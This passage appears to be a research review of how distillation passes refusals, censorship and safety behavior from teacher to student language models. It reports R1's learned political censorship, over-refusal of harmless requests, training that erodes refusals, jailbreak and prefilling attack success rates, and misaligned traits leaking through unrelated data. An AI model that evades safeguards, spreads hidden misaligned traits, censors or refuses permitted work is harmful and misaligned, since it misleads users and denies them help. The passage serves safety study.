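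The six students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of these questions, or 15 to 30 of the 10,030. Most of the censored questions were about Tiananmen Square. Unlike R1, the students usually wrote something in the space for reasoning before they refused. In one case, this was a stock introduction in which the student called itself DeepSeek-R1.

The questions in this set were chosen because R1 censored them, so its rate is 100% and any other model would probably score lower. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of them. The students censored far fewer than that, so on this test they inherited almost none of R1's constraint.

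### Thirty answers about Taiwan

The same researchers then tried to pass on the censorship deliberately. They took 1,000 reasoning examples that an earlier project had assembled for distillation, added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mixture. They tested the students on 200 other questions about Taiwan. The student trained on ten censored answers gave censored answers to 82% of the test questions, and the one trained on thirty did so for 95.5%.

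The students differed only in the added answers, and the test questions were not in their training data. A student can therefore acquire this kind of constraint with very little training if the teacher's answers show it.

The wording of the answers mattered more than their variety. Ten answers chosen to cover different aspects of Taiwan gave 84.5%, barely more than ten chosen at random. When Naseh and colleagues replaced the stock replies with one fixed refusal sentence, ten examples gave 98.5%. They suggest that identical wording is easier to memorize.

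A developer who looked only at benchmark scores might not notice any of this. The student with thirty censored answers scored 81.2% on a set of math problems, compared with 84.6% for the student with none. It did slightly better on a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 43.4% compared with 41.9%.

As the number of censored answers rose, the students also censored more questions about ten other sensitive subjects, though the effect was weaker than for Taiwan. On ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics, they more often answered without reasoning first. They didn't refuse these questions, and their answers weren't necessarily wrong. R1's censored answers are evasive and lack reasoning, and the students seem to have learned to skip the reasoning as a separate habit.

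DeepSeek's training data could have included several hundred censored answers with little visible result, if the effect in this experiment depends on the share of censored answers and not the number. The experiment used 30 censored answers among 1,030 examples, a share of 2.9%. The same share of DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 samples would be about 23,000 answers. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that a few of DeepSeek's samples were censored, but they leave the question open. DeepSeek may have asked R1 few political questions, since it wanted student models that were good at reasoning, or it may have filtered the answers.

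### Conflicting tests of the same students

Two other groups found a good deal of censorship in R1's students. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, gave three of the Qwen-based students 1,455 questions that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. The 1.5-billion-parameter student refused 25% of them, the 7-billion one 32%, and the 32-billion one 44%. All three refused these questions more often than plainly harmful requests.

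Some of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Naseh and colleagues found that o3-mini, an American model, declined about 83% of a public collection of questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many of them asked for help with something harmful. They built their own set to exclude such questions. Cyberey and Evans used public collections without that filter, and some of their questions were ones an older Qwen model had refused. A student built on Qwen might have refused those before it learned anything from R1.

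A second result is harder to explain by the choice of questions. The students skipped their reasoning on 60–75% of the sensitive questions but on only about 5% or less of the harmful and harmless ones. When they skipped it without refusing, the answer often followed the Chinese government's position. The Qwen models they were built on don't write out reasoning in R1's format, so the students probably learned from R1's answers to skip it on political questions. This suggests that DeepSeek's samples did include some censored answers.

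Prompt format may explain why this behavior hardly appeared in the larger test. DeepSeek recommends a format that makes these models reason first, while Cyberey and Evans let the models skip this reasoning. If the larger test used DeepSeek's format, that would have suppressed the behavior being counted.

The clearest sign of inheritance comes from a student built on Llama. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for subjects that R1's 70-billion-parameter student and its base model, Llama-3.3-70B, each refuse to discuss. The two lists differed substantially, and the student's included criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. Llama is an American model, so R1's answers are the most likely source of that refusal. This kind of search can find rare refusals but doesn't measure how often they occur. In the larger test, the same student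 had the lowest censorship rate of the six, at 0.15%.

Missing reasoning is also an imperfect sign of censorship. In a sample of 300 responses, half of them refusals, Rager and colleagues found that the student skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but also when it gave short answers to harmless questions. The 60–75% figure therefore probably overstates how much the Qwen-based students censor.

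The most likely explanation for all these results is that the students learned a weak form of R1's habit, which appears on some questions and in some formats. They had few other sources to learn it from. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that DeepSeek made two of the students by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's samples, with no reinforcement learning afterward. R1, however, went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe.

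These two students also refuse harmful requests in similar ways. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests that the Llama-based student sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. The first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the student refused, even when the alternative first sentences meant nearly the same thing. For one request about identity theft, the student complied in almost all of 15 attempts with one opening, and refused every time with a very similar one. The Qwen-based student responded to the same openings in broadly the same way, although its starting model came from a different company.

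Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students may have learned from R1 which openings lead to refusal. If so, the students acquired R1's verbal cues for refusing along with a tendency to refuse. But the researchers did not test the same openings on a student trained on a different teacher's answers. An opening that treats the request as someone else's might lead any reasoning model to refuse.

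### Safety before and after distillation

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, tested all six students for ordinary safety in Chinese. They compared each student with the model they took to be its starting point. One test used multiple-choice questions to check whether the model could identify risky content, such as discrimination or violations of other people's rights. Another posed risky questions and measured how often the model refused and how often it gave a harmful answer. The table gives percentages before and after distillation.

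| Student | Risks identified | Questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

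Four of the six students became worse at identifying risks, and two became better. All six became worse at recognizing discrimination, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's score falling from 61.5% to 36.1%. Yet four of the six gave fewer harmful answers than before, and the two that gave more had previously given none.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation damages safety. R1's own scores can be calculated from the averages they published for all seven R1 models. R1 identified about 71.4% of the risks, refused about 67.6% of the risky questions and gave harmful answers to about 0.7%. The three students that were far better than R1 at identifying risks before distillation all fell toward its level, and the weakest student rose toward it. The students may have been imitating R1's mediocre judgment of risk, but ordinary forgetting would also pull down the highest scores, so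 the pattern is only suggestive.

R1 refused more of the risky questions than any of the students did before distillation, so a student that copied its behavior should have refused more afterward. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did. Four students refused less, and one refused as often as before.

The improvements may also have little to do with safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter Llama student improved because R1's samples included a lot of Chinese, while Llama's original training data included little. A model that handles Chinese better will do better on a safety test in Chinese. They think the smallest Qwen student, which specialized in math, may have gained some safety knowledge that it lacked.

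All of these figures compare a student with the model before training, so they can't isolate what R1 contributed. The China Unicom team also used chat versions of Qwen and Llama as the starting models for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, while Yamaguchi and colleagues list the versions without chat training. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, the "before" figures for these two students belong to closely related models that had been through safety training. A lower score afterward then doesn't mean that the student lost anything, because it may never have had the chat version's refusals.

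The students could have learned more caution from suitable text. The China Unicom team fine-tuned them on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with reasoning. On average, the share of risks the students identified then rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, and the share of risky questions they refused rose from 59.4% to 66.9%. The share of their answers that were harmful fell from 3.1% to 1.6%.

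### When demonstrations of refusal fail

A student can become less safe by studying a safe teacher's answers to harmful requests, even though the Taiwan experiment makes teaching by example look easy. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to make small models refuse harmful requests in many languages. They sent about 28,000 such requests in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful requests from a different collection, which included some languages absent from the training data.

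The teacher answered 3.1% of the test requests unsafely. After training on its replies, Gemma-2-2B answered 21.6% unsafely, up from 5.0%. Qwen3-8B went from 5.7% to 8.3% and Llama-3-8B from 12.5% to 13.9%. Repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's is not statistically significant. The training method doesn't seem to explain the increase. The researchers had trained a small set of added parameters, and when they trained all of Gemma's parameters instead, it still reached 19.8%. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe.

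The content of o1-mini's replies is part of the explanation. An automated grader classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline. The borderline replies were harmless but engaged with the subject, for example by discussing controversial history or carefully handling an unsafe role-play. A large model may be able to stop before such a reply becomes harmful, but a small model that imitates it may learn mainly to engage.

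Removing the borderline replies helped all three students. Llama's rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, so both ended up safer than before any training. Gemma's rate fell from 21.6% to 12.0%, which is still more than double its original rate. The smaller training set may account for some of the improvement. Removing the same number of replies at random would show how much.

Gemma's result is hard to explain, since its training text now consisted of simple refusals. Zhang and colleagues propose that narrow training made the students forget some of what they had learned earlier, and all three scored 5 to 8 points lower on a test of school math. But Llama's and Qwen's math scores fell about as much after training on simple refusals alone, and both models became safer. Forgetting may still explain Gemma's result, though the drop in math scores doesn't predict whether a model will refuse less.

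The students may still have inherited some constraint from o1-mini, because a student trained on an unconstrained model's answers to 28,000 harmful requests would almost certainly have been far less safe. Gemma, for example, may have inherited some of o1-mini's constraint while losing more of its own.

With reasoning models, the student copies the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answer, which creates another way to fail. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) collected R1's answers to disguised harmful requests and kept 1,000 that a safety classifier had approved. They trained four reasoning models on these answers, including three of R1's own students, and tested them on 50 harmful questions, both as written and as reworded by two automated attacks. On average, unsafe answers fell from 63.3% to 38.0% of attempts for R1's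 7-billion-parameter student, but only from 60.0% to 58.0% for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers found five risky patterns in R1's reasoning. Sometimes R1 failed to notice that a request was harmful, wavered over whether to fulfill it, mentioned harmful details while explaining why it should refuse, or gave a final answer that contradicted its reasoning. In a subtler fifth pattern, which they call *weak vacillation*, R1 firmly rejected the harmful part of a request but hesitated over an innocent-looking part, such as whether to play the character the user described.

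The safety classifier removed most examples of the other four patterns. But weak vacillation contains nothing harmful, so it passed, and its share of the answers rose from 33% to 66%. To measure its effect, the researchers trained students on sets of 250 answers. Removing the other patterns made no difference as long as weak vacillation remained. When they removed that too, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 45% to 21%. So an answer that looks safe can teach a student to comply partially, which may be unsafe when the request is different.

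Only 6.6% of R1's original answers were free of all five patterns. The researchers had R1 write new answers instead of discarding the rest, telling it to consider the risks first and refuse without looking for ways to help. Training on the new answers lowered the average rate of unsafe answers to between 3.3% and 6.7% in all four models. But the students also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. For Qwen3-14B, such refusals rose from 2.7% to 10.7%.

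R1 wrote both sets of answers with the same parameters, but one set produced much safer students than the other. What a student learns from written answers therefore depends heavily on how the developer prompts the teacher, and describing the teacher as safe or unsafe won't predict it.

### How much the student needs to see

Zhang and colleagues also tried training on a fixed refusal with no reasoning, which might help if hesitant reasoning is the problem. R1's 7-billion-parameter student still gave unsafe answers 63.3% of the time, and its refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.8% to 10.0%. The same training cut Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 60.0% to 1.3%, but its programming score dropped sharply.

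Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, got a different result with the same 7-billion-parameter student. After training on 1,000 plain refusals, its average rate of unsafe answers fell from 66.7% to 27.4%. The two studies used different tests and different demonstrations. The earlier researchers left the reasoning blank, while the later study used a short statement that the model should not answer. A model that normally reasons before it answers may seldom leave its reasoning blank, and when it doesn't, it never reaches the refusal it learned to write after the blank.

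Two differences may explain the contrast between these results and the Taiwan experiment, in which ten fixed refusals without reasoning were nearly enough to censor a whole subject. Questions about Taiwan are easy to recognize, usually by a single word, while harmful requests have no word in common and people often try to disguise them. The Taiwan student was also learning R1's style of reasoning for the first time, whereas R1's own student already had the habit of reasoning before it answered.

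Shen and colleagues had more success with answers that explain the harm. A strong teacher describes what the user actually wants and how the request disguises it, then refuses. Training on a thousand such answers cut the student's rate to 6.7%. The student's average score on math, science and general knowledge rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.2%, whereas training on plain refusals had lowered it to 59.9%. The two training sets also contained different requests, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

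However, training on explanations doesn't fully replace the student's earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small and medium-sized models on safety reasoning from larger reasoning models. The teachers were given a safety policy when they wrote the reasoning, and the researchers removed the policy from the training text so that the students would learn to apply it from memory. Stronger teachers gave fewer harmful answers themselves but did not always produce safer students.

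The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time. To find out where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each student with its own earlier self. For an answer of length $L$, they computed

$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\big)$$

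where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained student, $\pi_0$ is the same model before distillation, and $t_{<l}$ is the text up to position $l$, including the request. A small $\overline{D}$ means that the training hardly changed what the model would write at each point. Unsafe answers had a smaller $\overline{D}$ than safe ones. The model's internal activations at the end of an answer gave a sharper separation, with unsafe answers again closer to the original model.

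Pathmanathan and Huang then had each student write eight answers and kept the one whose activations were least like the original model's. This reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 28–35% on three tests, averaged across their combinations of teacher and student. The method still worked after the students had undergone further reinforcement learning for safety.

The researchers attribute the unsafe answers to the original model, which fits the evidence but isn't the only possible explanation. The training taught the students to write policy reasoning followed by a refusal, a form the original model would rarely produce. Any answer that departs from this form will therefore look more like the original model's, wherever the harmful content came from. But if the researchers are right, distillation added a new way of responding without removing the old one. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' student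 learned to act as if it knew no Korean but quickly recovered the language.

### Harmless answers and prompt format

Many distillers train the student only on harmless tasks, so it never sees a refusal. There is little evidence that a cautious teacher helps in that case. Tang and Yen's student models learned from ordinary task answers and shifted toward their teacher's attitude to harm, but tests of refusal showed no consistent effect. Budathoki and colleagues found in September 2026 that training on harmless answers can also remove refusals the student already had.

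How many refusals a student loses depends on whether its training text includes the special markers that show chat models where each turn begins and ends. Developers usually treat these markers as a technicality. Budathoki and colleagues trained two versions of each student on the same instructions, one with the markers and one on plain text, and tested both with the markers, as in normal use. Gemma-2-2B's compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when trained with markers, but only to 19.2% without. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with markers and to 17.8% without. The Llama student refused less on HarmBench after either kind of training, but the drop was larger with markers.

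The difference was visible in the models' activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and used the result as the direction along which the model separates the two. After plain-text training, this direction in Gemma was almost the same as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. After training with markers, the similarity was 0.53, and the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction had shrunk by about half.

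One explanation is that the model learned to refuse in the chat format. Training on thousands of chat examples in which a helpful answer directly follows the user's turn may weaken the connection between that turn and a refusal, while training on plain text leaves the connection mostly unchanged.

Another possible explanation is that the plain-text students changed less. Gemma's score for how closely its answers match reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with markers but only to 23.6 without them. Budathoki and colleagues doubt that weaker learning explains the result, because a Llama student trained on plain text with a teacher followed instructions less well than one trained with markers and no teacher, yet complied with more harmful requests. That objection is fair for Llama, but for Gemma and Qwen, the students that learned least were also the ones that kept most of their refusals.

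Training on plain text looks less protective when the students are tested without markers. In that format, Gemma complied with 19.9% of the SORRY-Bench requests before distillation, and its plain-text student complied with 41.0%. Qwen's compliance rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. These students did refuse less often than before, mainly in the format they were trained on. Most users of a chat product would never see that format, but a developer who builds directly on the model might.

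The teacher's format also matters. Gemma complied with 18.3% of the requests when only the student's text had markers, and with 16.9% when only the teacher's did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but these figures suggest that, when there is a teacher, serious damage requires markers in both texts. Training with markers and no teacher was just as damaging, so a teacher that read plain text seems to have limited the change that the written answers alone would have caused. If it also kept the student from learning the task, it defeated the purpose of distilling.

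When the training data mixed the two formats, with markers in half of the examples, Gemma gained nearly all of the improvement in following instructions, with a score of 29.6, but the model still complied with 38.9% of the harmful requests. These experiments used one collection of everyday instructions and trained only a small set of added parameters. Budathoki and colleagues did not test code or math, the skills distillers most often want from a stronger model.

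## Training on a teacher's scores for the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for every token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student then writes new answers for the next round. If the phone company's model begins its answer to the wifi question with "Sure, you will need", the teacher can score what comes next, whereas a set of written refusals would contain no examples that start this way.

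### The first word of an answer

Suppose an answer to the wifi question has two tokens. The first is "Sure" or "Sorry". After "Sure", the second is "here", which leads into the instructions, or "but", which leads into a refusal. The student starts with "Sure" 90% of the time, and when it does, it writes "here" next 98% of the time. The teacher would start with "Sure" only 5% of the time, but if "Sure" is already there, it would write "here" next 90% of the time.

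The reverse divergence is 2.38 at the first token and 0.05 at the second, so the student and teacher differ almost entirely at the first token. That token also has more effect on the outcome. Initially, 88% of the student's answers lead into the instructions. Matching the teacher only at the second token would lower this to 81%, while matching it only at the first would lower it to 4.9%.

Real answers show a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues found that a safety-prompted copy of a model disagreed with the original mainly in the first ten tokens. The disagreement was largest at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at the formatting that starts a titled document. These tokens stood out even after the researchers allowed for their position in the answer.

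A student that always complies is harder to correct. With two choices, the reverse divergence changes with the student's log-odds of writing "Sure" at the rate

$$p(1-p)(s-s_T)$$

where $p$ is the student's probability of writing "Sure", $s$ is its log-odds, and $s_T$ is the teacher's log-odds. For the student above, this is 0.46. A student that writes "Sure" 99.9% of the time disagrees with the teacher even more, but the rate is only 0.01, because $1-p$ is almost zero. For the forward divergence, the rate is simply the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.95 for this student.

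*PolicyAlign* (2026) still prefers the reverse divergence for safety, on the grounds that the student needs to avoid unsafe answers but doesn't need to reproduce every refusal the teacher might write. Fu and colleagues compared the options on their smallest model. It gave harmful answers to 11.8% of harmful requests after training with the forward divergence, 13.6% with the reverse and 15.4% with an equal mix. It refused 10.3% of harmless requests with the forward divergence, 8.5% with the reverse and 6.4% with the mix. One would expect the mix to fall between the other two, so some of these differences may be noise.

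### A copy of the student as the teacher

In Fu and colleagues' method, OPSA, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction before each prompt, so the method doesn't need a separate safe model. For harmful prompts, the instruction is that the request is harmful and the only allowed action is to refuse. For harmless prompts, it is to answer fully and without disclaimers. The student sees neither instruction, so it has to learn which response each prompt calls for.

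This design makes it easy to isolate the teacher's effect. Without the instructions, the copy would assign the same probabilities as the untrained student, and training would change nothing. The untrained student is therefore equivalent to one trained with an unconstrained teacher and can be used as the comparison.

The researchers chose the refusal instruction from 30 candidates by its *teacher flip rate*, their term for the share of harmful requests that the copy answered unsafely without the instruction but safely with it. For Qwen3-0.6B, a one-sentence instruction had a flip rate of 11%, and the student trained with it still gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests. The strictest of the three instructions they tried in training had a flip rate of 77.5%, and the student trained with it gave harmful answers to 5.1%. How much of a constraint the student acquires thus depends heavily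 on how strongly the teacher shows it.

Fu and colleagues' averages suggest that over-refusal rose with the flip rate, although the researchers report that it did not. The same student refused 0.3% of the harmless requests in the WildBenign test after training with the weak instruction and 23.5% after training with the strict one.

Their main comparison is with two ways of training on written demonstrations. In one, a larger model wrote the answers. In the other, the model being trained wrote its own refusals under a refusal instruction, and a safety classifier removed the unsafe ones. All the methods drew on the same collection of prompts. These are the averages for five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters:

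| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| Answers from a larger model | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| The model's own written answers | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| Teacher's scores (OPSA) | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

On average, OPSA lowered reasoning scores by 0.4 points, compared with 3.5 for training on the model's own written answers. Some models differed from the average pattern. Qwen3-8B gave slightly more harmful answers with OPSA, 1.9% compared with 1.1%. Qwen3-1.7B gave far fewer harmful answers, 3.9% compared with 13.8%, but refused 20.8% of the harmless requests in WildBenign, compared with 7.6%.

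Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to training on the student's own text. But OPSA also gives the student the teacher's full probabilities, whereas the demonstrations give it only words, and OPSA's teacher is explicitly instructed not to refuse harmless requests. Either difference could account for part of the gain.

The researchers also tested the students against four kinds of attack. OPSA did best against *prefilling*, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's response, here a sentence about providing clear instructions. Prefilling succeeded in 14.3% of attempts against DeepSeek-R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student after training on its own written answers, and in 3.6% after OPSA. It never succeeded against two of the Qwen models after OPSA. A likely reason is that students often start responses badly during OPSA training, and the teacher then scores what they write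 next, while written refusals rarely start badly.

OPSA did worse against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request based on the target's answers. It was less robust than training on the written answers for three of the five models. PAIR succeeded in 12.8% of attempts against Qwen3-8B after OPSA, compared with 8.6% after training on the written answers. Jailbreak templates written by people also worked better against R1's 8-billion-parameter student after OPSA, succeeding in 20.9% of attempts compared with 10.8%. So the students' refusals held up well when an attacker tampered with the start of the response, but less reliably when the attacker disguised the request.

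### A teacher that refuses almost everything

The teacher in *SafeSteer* is more extreme and refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. *SafeSteer* compared a model's internal activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal, then created the teacher by adding that direction to the activations at every token. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, the steered Qwen2.5-7B replied that cleaning one was not recommended or safe.

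The student was the same model without the steering. It wrote eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compared its probabilities with the teacher's for only 50 tokens. To choose these, the researchers had the teacher write refusals to harmless instructions. At each of the first five to seven positions, they gave a vote to each of the 200 tokens whose probability the steering had raised most, then kept the 50 with the most votes. Votes from the first position went to words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Later positions added "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", which help explain a refusal.

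The loss at each position is the reverse divergence with most of the vocabulary left out:

$$\sum_{v\in S} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens, and $p$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Leaving out the other tokens changes what the loss rewards. Each term is lowest when $p(v) = p_T(v)/e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 0.33, so the student is under pressure to refuse less strongly than the teacher. When the researchers rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to one, which removes this limit, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers fell from 1.5% to 0.2%. But its average score on general abilities also fell, from 69.2 to 66.1.

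The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers on seven safety tests, and how often it refused the 805 harmless instructions. Arrows show the change from before training to after.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Harmless refused by teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 → 0.9 | 2.2 → 4.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 → 1.5 | 1.4 → 2.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 → 4.1 | 2.1 → 2.2 | 100.0 |
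| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 → 3.5 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 99.9 |

The teachers gave almost no harmful answers, so Qwen2.5-7B closed about two-thirds of the gap with its teacher on harmful requests, but less than 2% of the gap on harmless ones. Qwen3-4B did much the same. These two students inherited much of their teachers' refusal of harmful requests and almost none of their excess refusal of harmless ones. The small increases in refusing harmless requests may not be real, since the researchers counted any answer containing a phrase such as "not recommended" as a refusal.

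The Llama results are weaker evidence about selective inheritance. Llama-3-8B closed only about 6% of the gap on harmful requests, so it had acquired very little refusal that could spread to harmless ones. The researchers trained the Llama students at a tenth of Qwen's learning rate, which may be why the students changed so little.

The narrow training probably explains the selectivity. The teacher would have refused the showerhead question, but it only scored answers to harmful prompts, where refusing everything looks the same as refusing with good judgment. The student could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so training could make it refuse more of the harmful ones without changing how it answered the rest.

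Restricting the loss to 50 tokens helped preserve other abilities. Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.8% on a math test with the restriction and 29.0% without it. But *SafeSteer* doesn't report how often the student refuses harmless instructions when the loss covers the whole vocabulary, so it's unclear whether the choice of tokens or the choice of prompts prevented over-refusal.

The choice of tokens can reverse the effect on safety. When the researchers selected tokens using answers from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, they got mostly line breaks and other formatting. After training on those tokens, the student gave harmful answers to 75% of the requests in one test, up from 1%.

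Other students have taken on unwanted caution from their teachers. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) gave the teacher a written set of safety principles, which made its answers short, cautious and much less varied. The pressure toward safety then made the student less expressive too. *SafeSteer*'s students might look less selective on a harder test, because most of the 805 instructions are everyday requests that a model has no good reason to refuse. In Fu and colleagues' study, the Qwen3-1.7B student that refused 20.8% of WildBenign requests refused only 2.9% in a different test of over-refusal.

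### Beyond the training prompts

The teacher corrects the student only on prompts that the developer chose. *EOPSA* (2026) argues that even on harmful prompts, the teacher's guidance collapses once the student has begun an unsafe answer. It adds that a refusal instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its caution, so part of the signal is unrelated to safety. OPSA's results against prefilling suggest that a strict enough instruction can preserve some guidance after an unsafe opening.

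A constraint a student acquires this way may also disappear in later training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a teacher whose safety would last. They used SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles, then trained the model on the results. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar model without this preparation. It responded to prompts from the safety material, and SafeLM scored its responses. The student also trained on ordinary instructions and safety examples.

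The researchers then fine-tuned the student and several comparison students on school math. Before the math training, all of them gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of harmful requests. Afterward, the rate was 5.2% for the student whose text SafeLM had scored, 14.2% for one with ordinary safety training and no teacher, and 15.5% for one trained on SafeLM's own text and probabilities. The first and third students both learned from SafeLM's probabilities, so comparing them gives better evidence than OPSA's that using the student's own text helps, although they were trained with different divergences.

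Shang and colleagues also replaced SafeLM with a teacher that had acquired its safety only through later training. The student again wrote its own text, but after the math training it gave harmful answers to 15.8% of requests. The durability therefore came from SafeLM and not just the method. The student taught by SafeLM did not inherit its weakness in other subjects, averaging 48.2% on four tests of general ability, compared with 27.4% for the version of SafeLM trained to follow instructions.

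The benefit was smaller for students from other model families. After the math training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 11.9% of requests, compared with 16.7% for the version without a teacher. For SmolLM2, the benefit disappeared when a fifth or more of the later training examples were harmful.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used only harmless training prompts, whereas all of the studies above included harmful or safety-related ones. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful responses on medicine or sports, to use as teachers. The student, the original Llama, answered ordinary prompts, and the teacher returned only the probability of each token the student wrote.

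Before training, 6.7% of the student's answers on the test prompts were coherent but harmful or misleading. After training on 1,200 varied prompts, 67.2% were, compared with 83.3% for the teachers. Training on 7,500 math problems raised the figure to only 24.5%. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, removing harmful answers from the student's own text before each update did not reduce the effect.

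Askin and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which a well-behaved teacher scored a misaligned student's answers to the same kind of ordinary prompts. The student ended up behaving almost like the original model. A teacher can therefore pass on good behavior without any prompts about safety, at least when the student starts from the same model and had that behavior before. Restoring good behavior may be easier than creating it in a student that never had it.

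Tang and Yen also trained their on-policy students, one Qwen and one Granite model, only on harmless prompts (6,943 knowledge questions). The gap between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers appeared in all three repetitions and came mostly from the harm-accepting teacher's effect. Even that teacher's Granite student avoided the harmful choice more often after training, in 33% of cases rather than 24%, so comparing it only with its score before training would have hidden the teacher's effect.

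Neither study reports how often students refuse harmful requests after on-policy training on harmless prompts, so it is still unclear whether a teacher can pass on its refusals this way.

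## Transfer of refusal behavior through unrelated data

The phone company's small model can pick up refusals from answers about chemistry and cooking only if a trait can pass through text that doesn't show it. This can happen, at least with trivial traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues called the effect *subliminal learning* in a 2025 preprint, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone.

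According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of this kind named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The preference also transferred when the data was code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the student of a misaligned teacher also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

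The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026).

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) paraphrase it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its topic, moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's.

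Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the main step in symbols. Suppose the student starts at parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher is at $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs on a given text differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. Here $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter increases slightly. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

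$$\delta \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever the two models' outputs on the text differ under this approximation, even if the text is a list of numbers.

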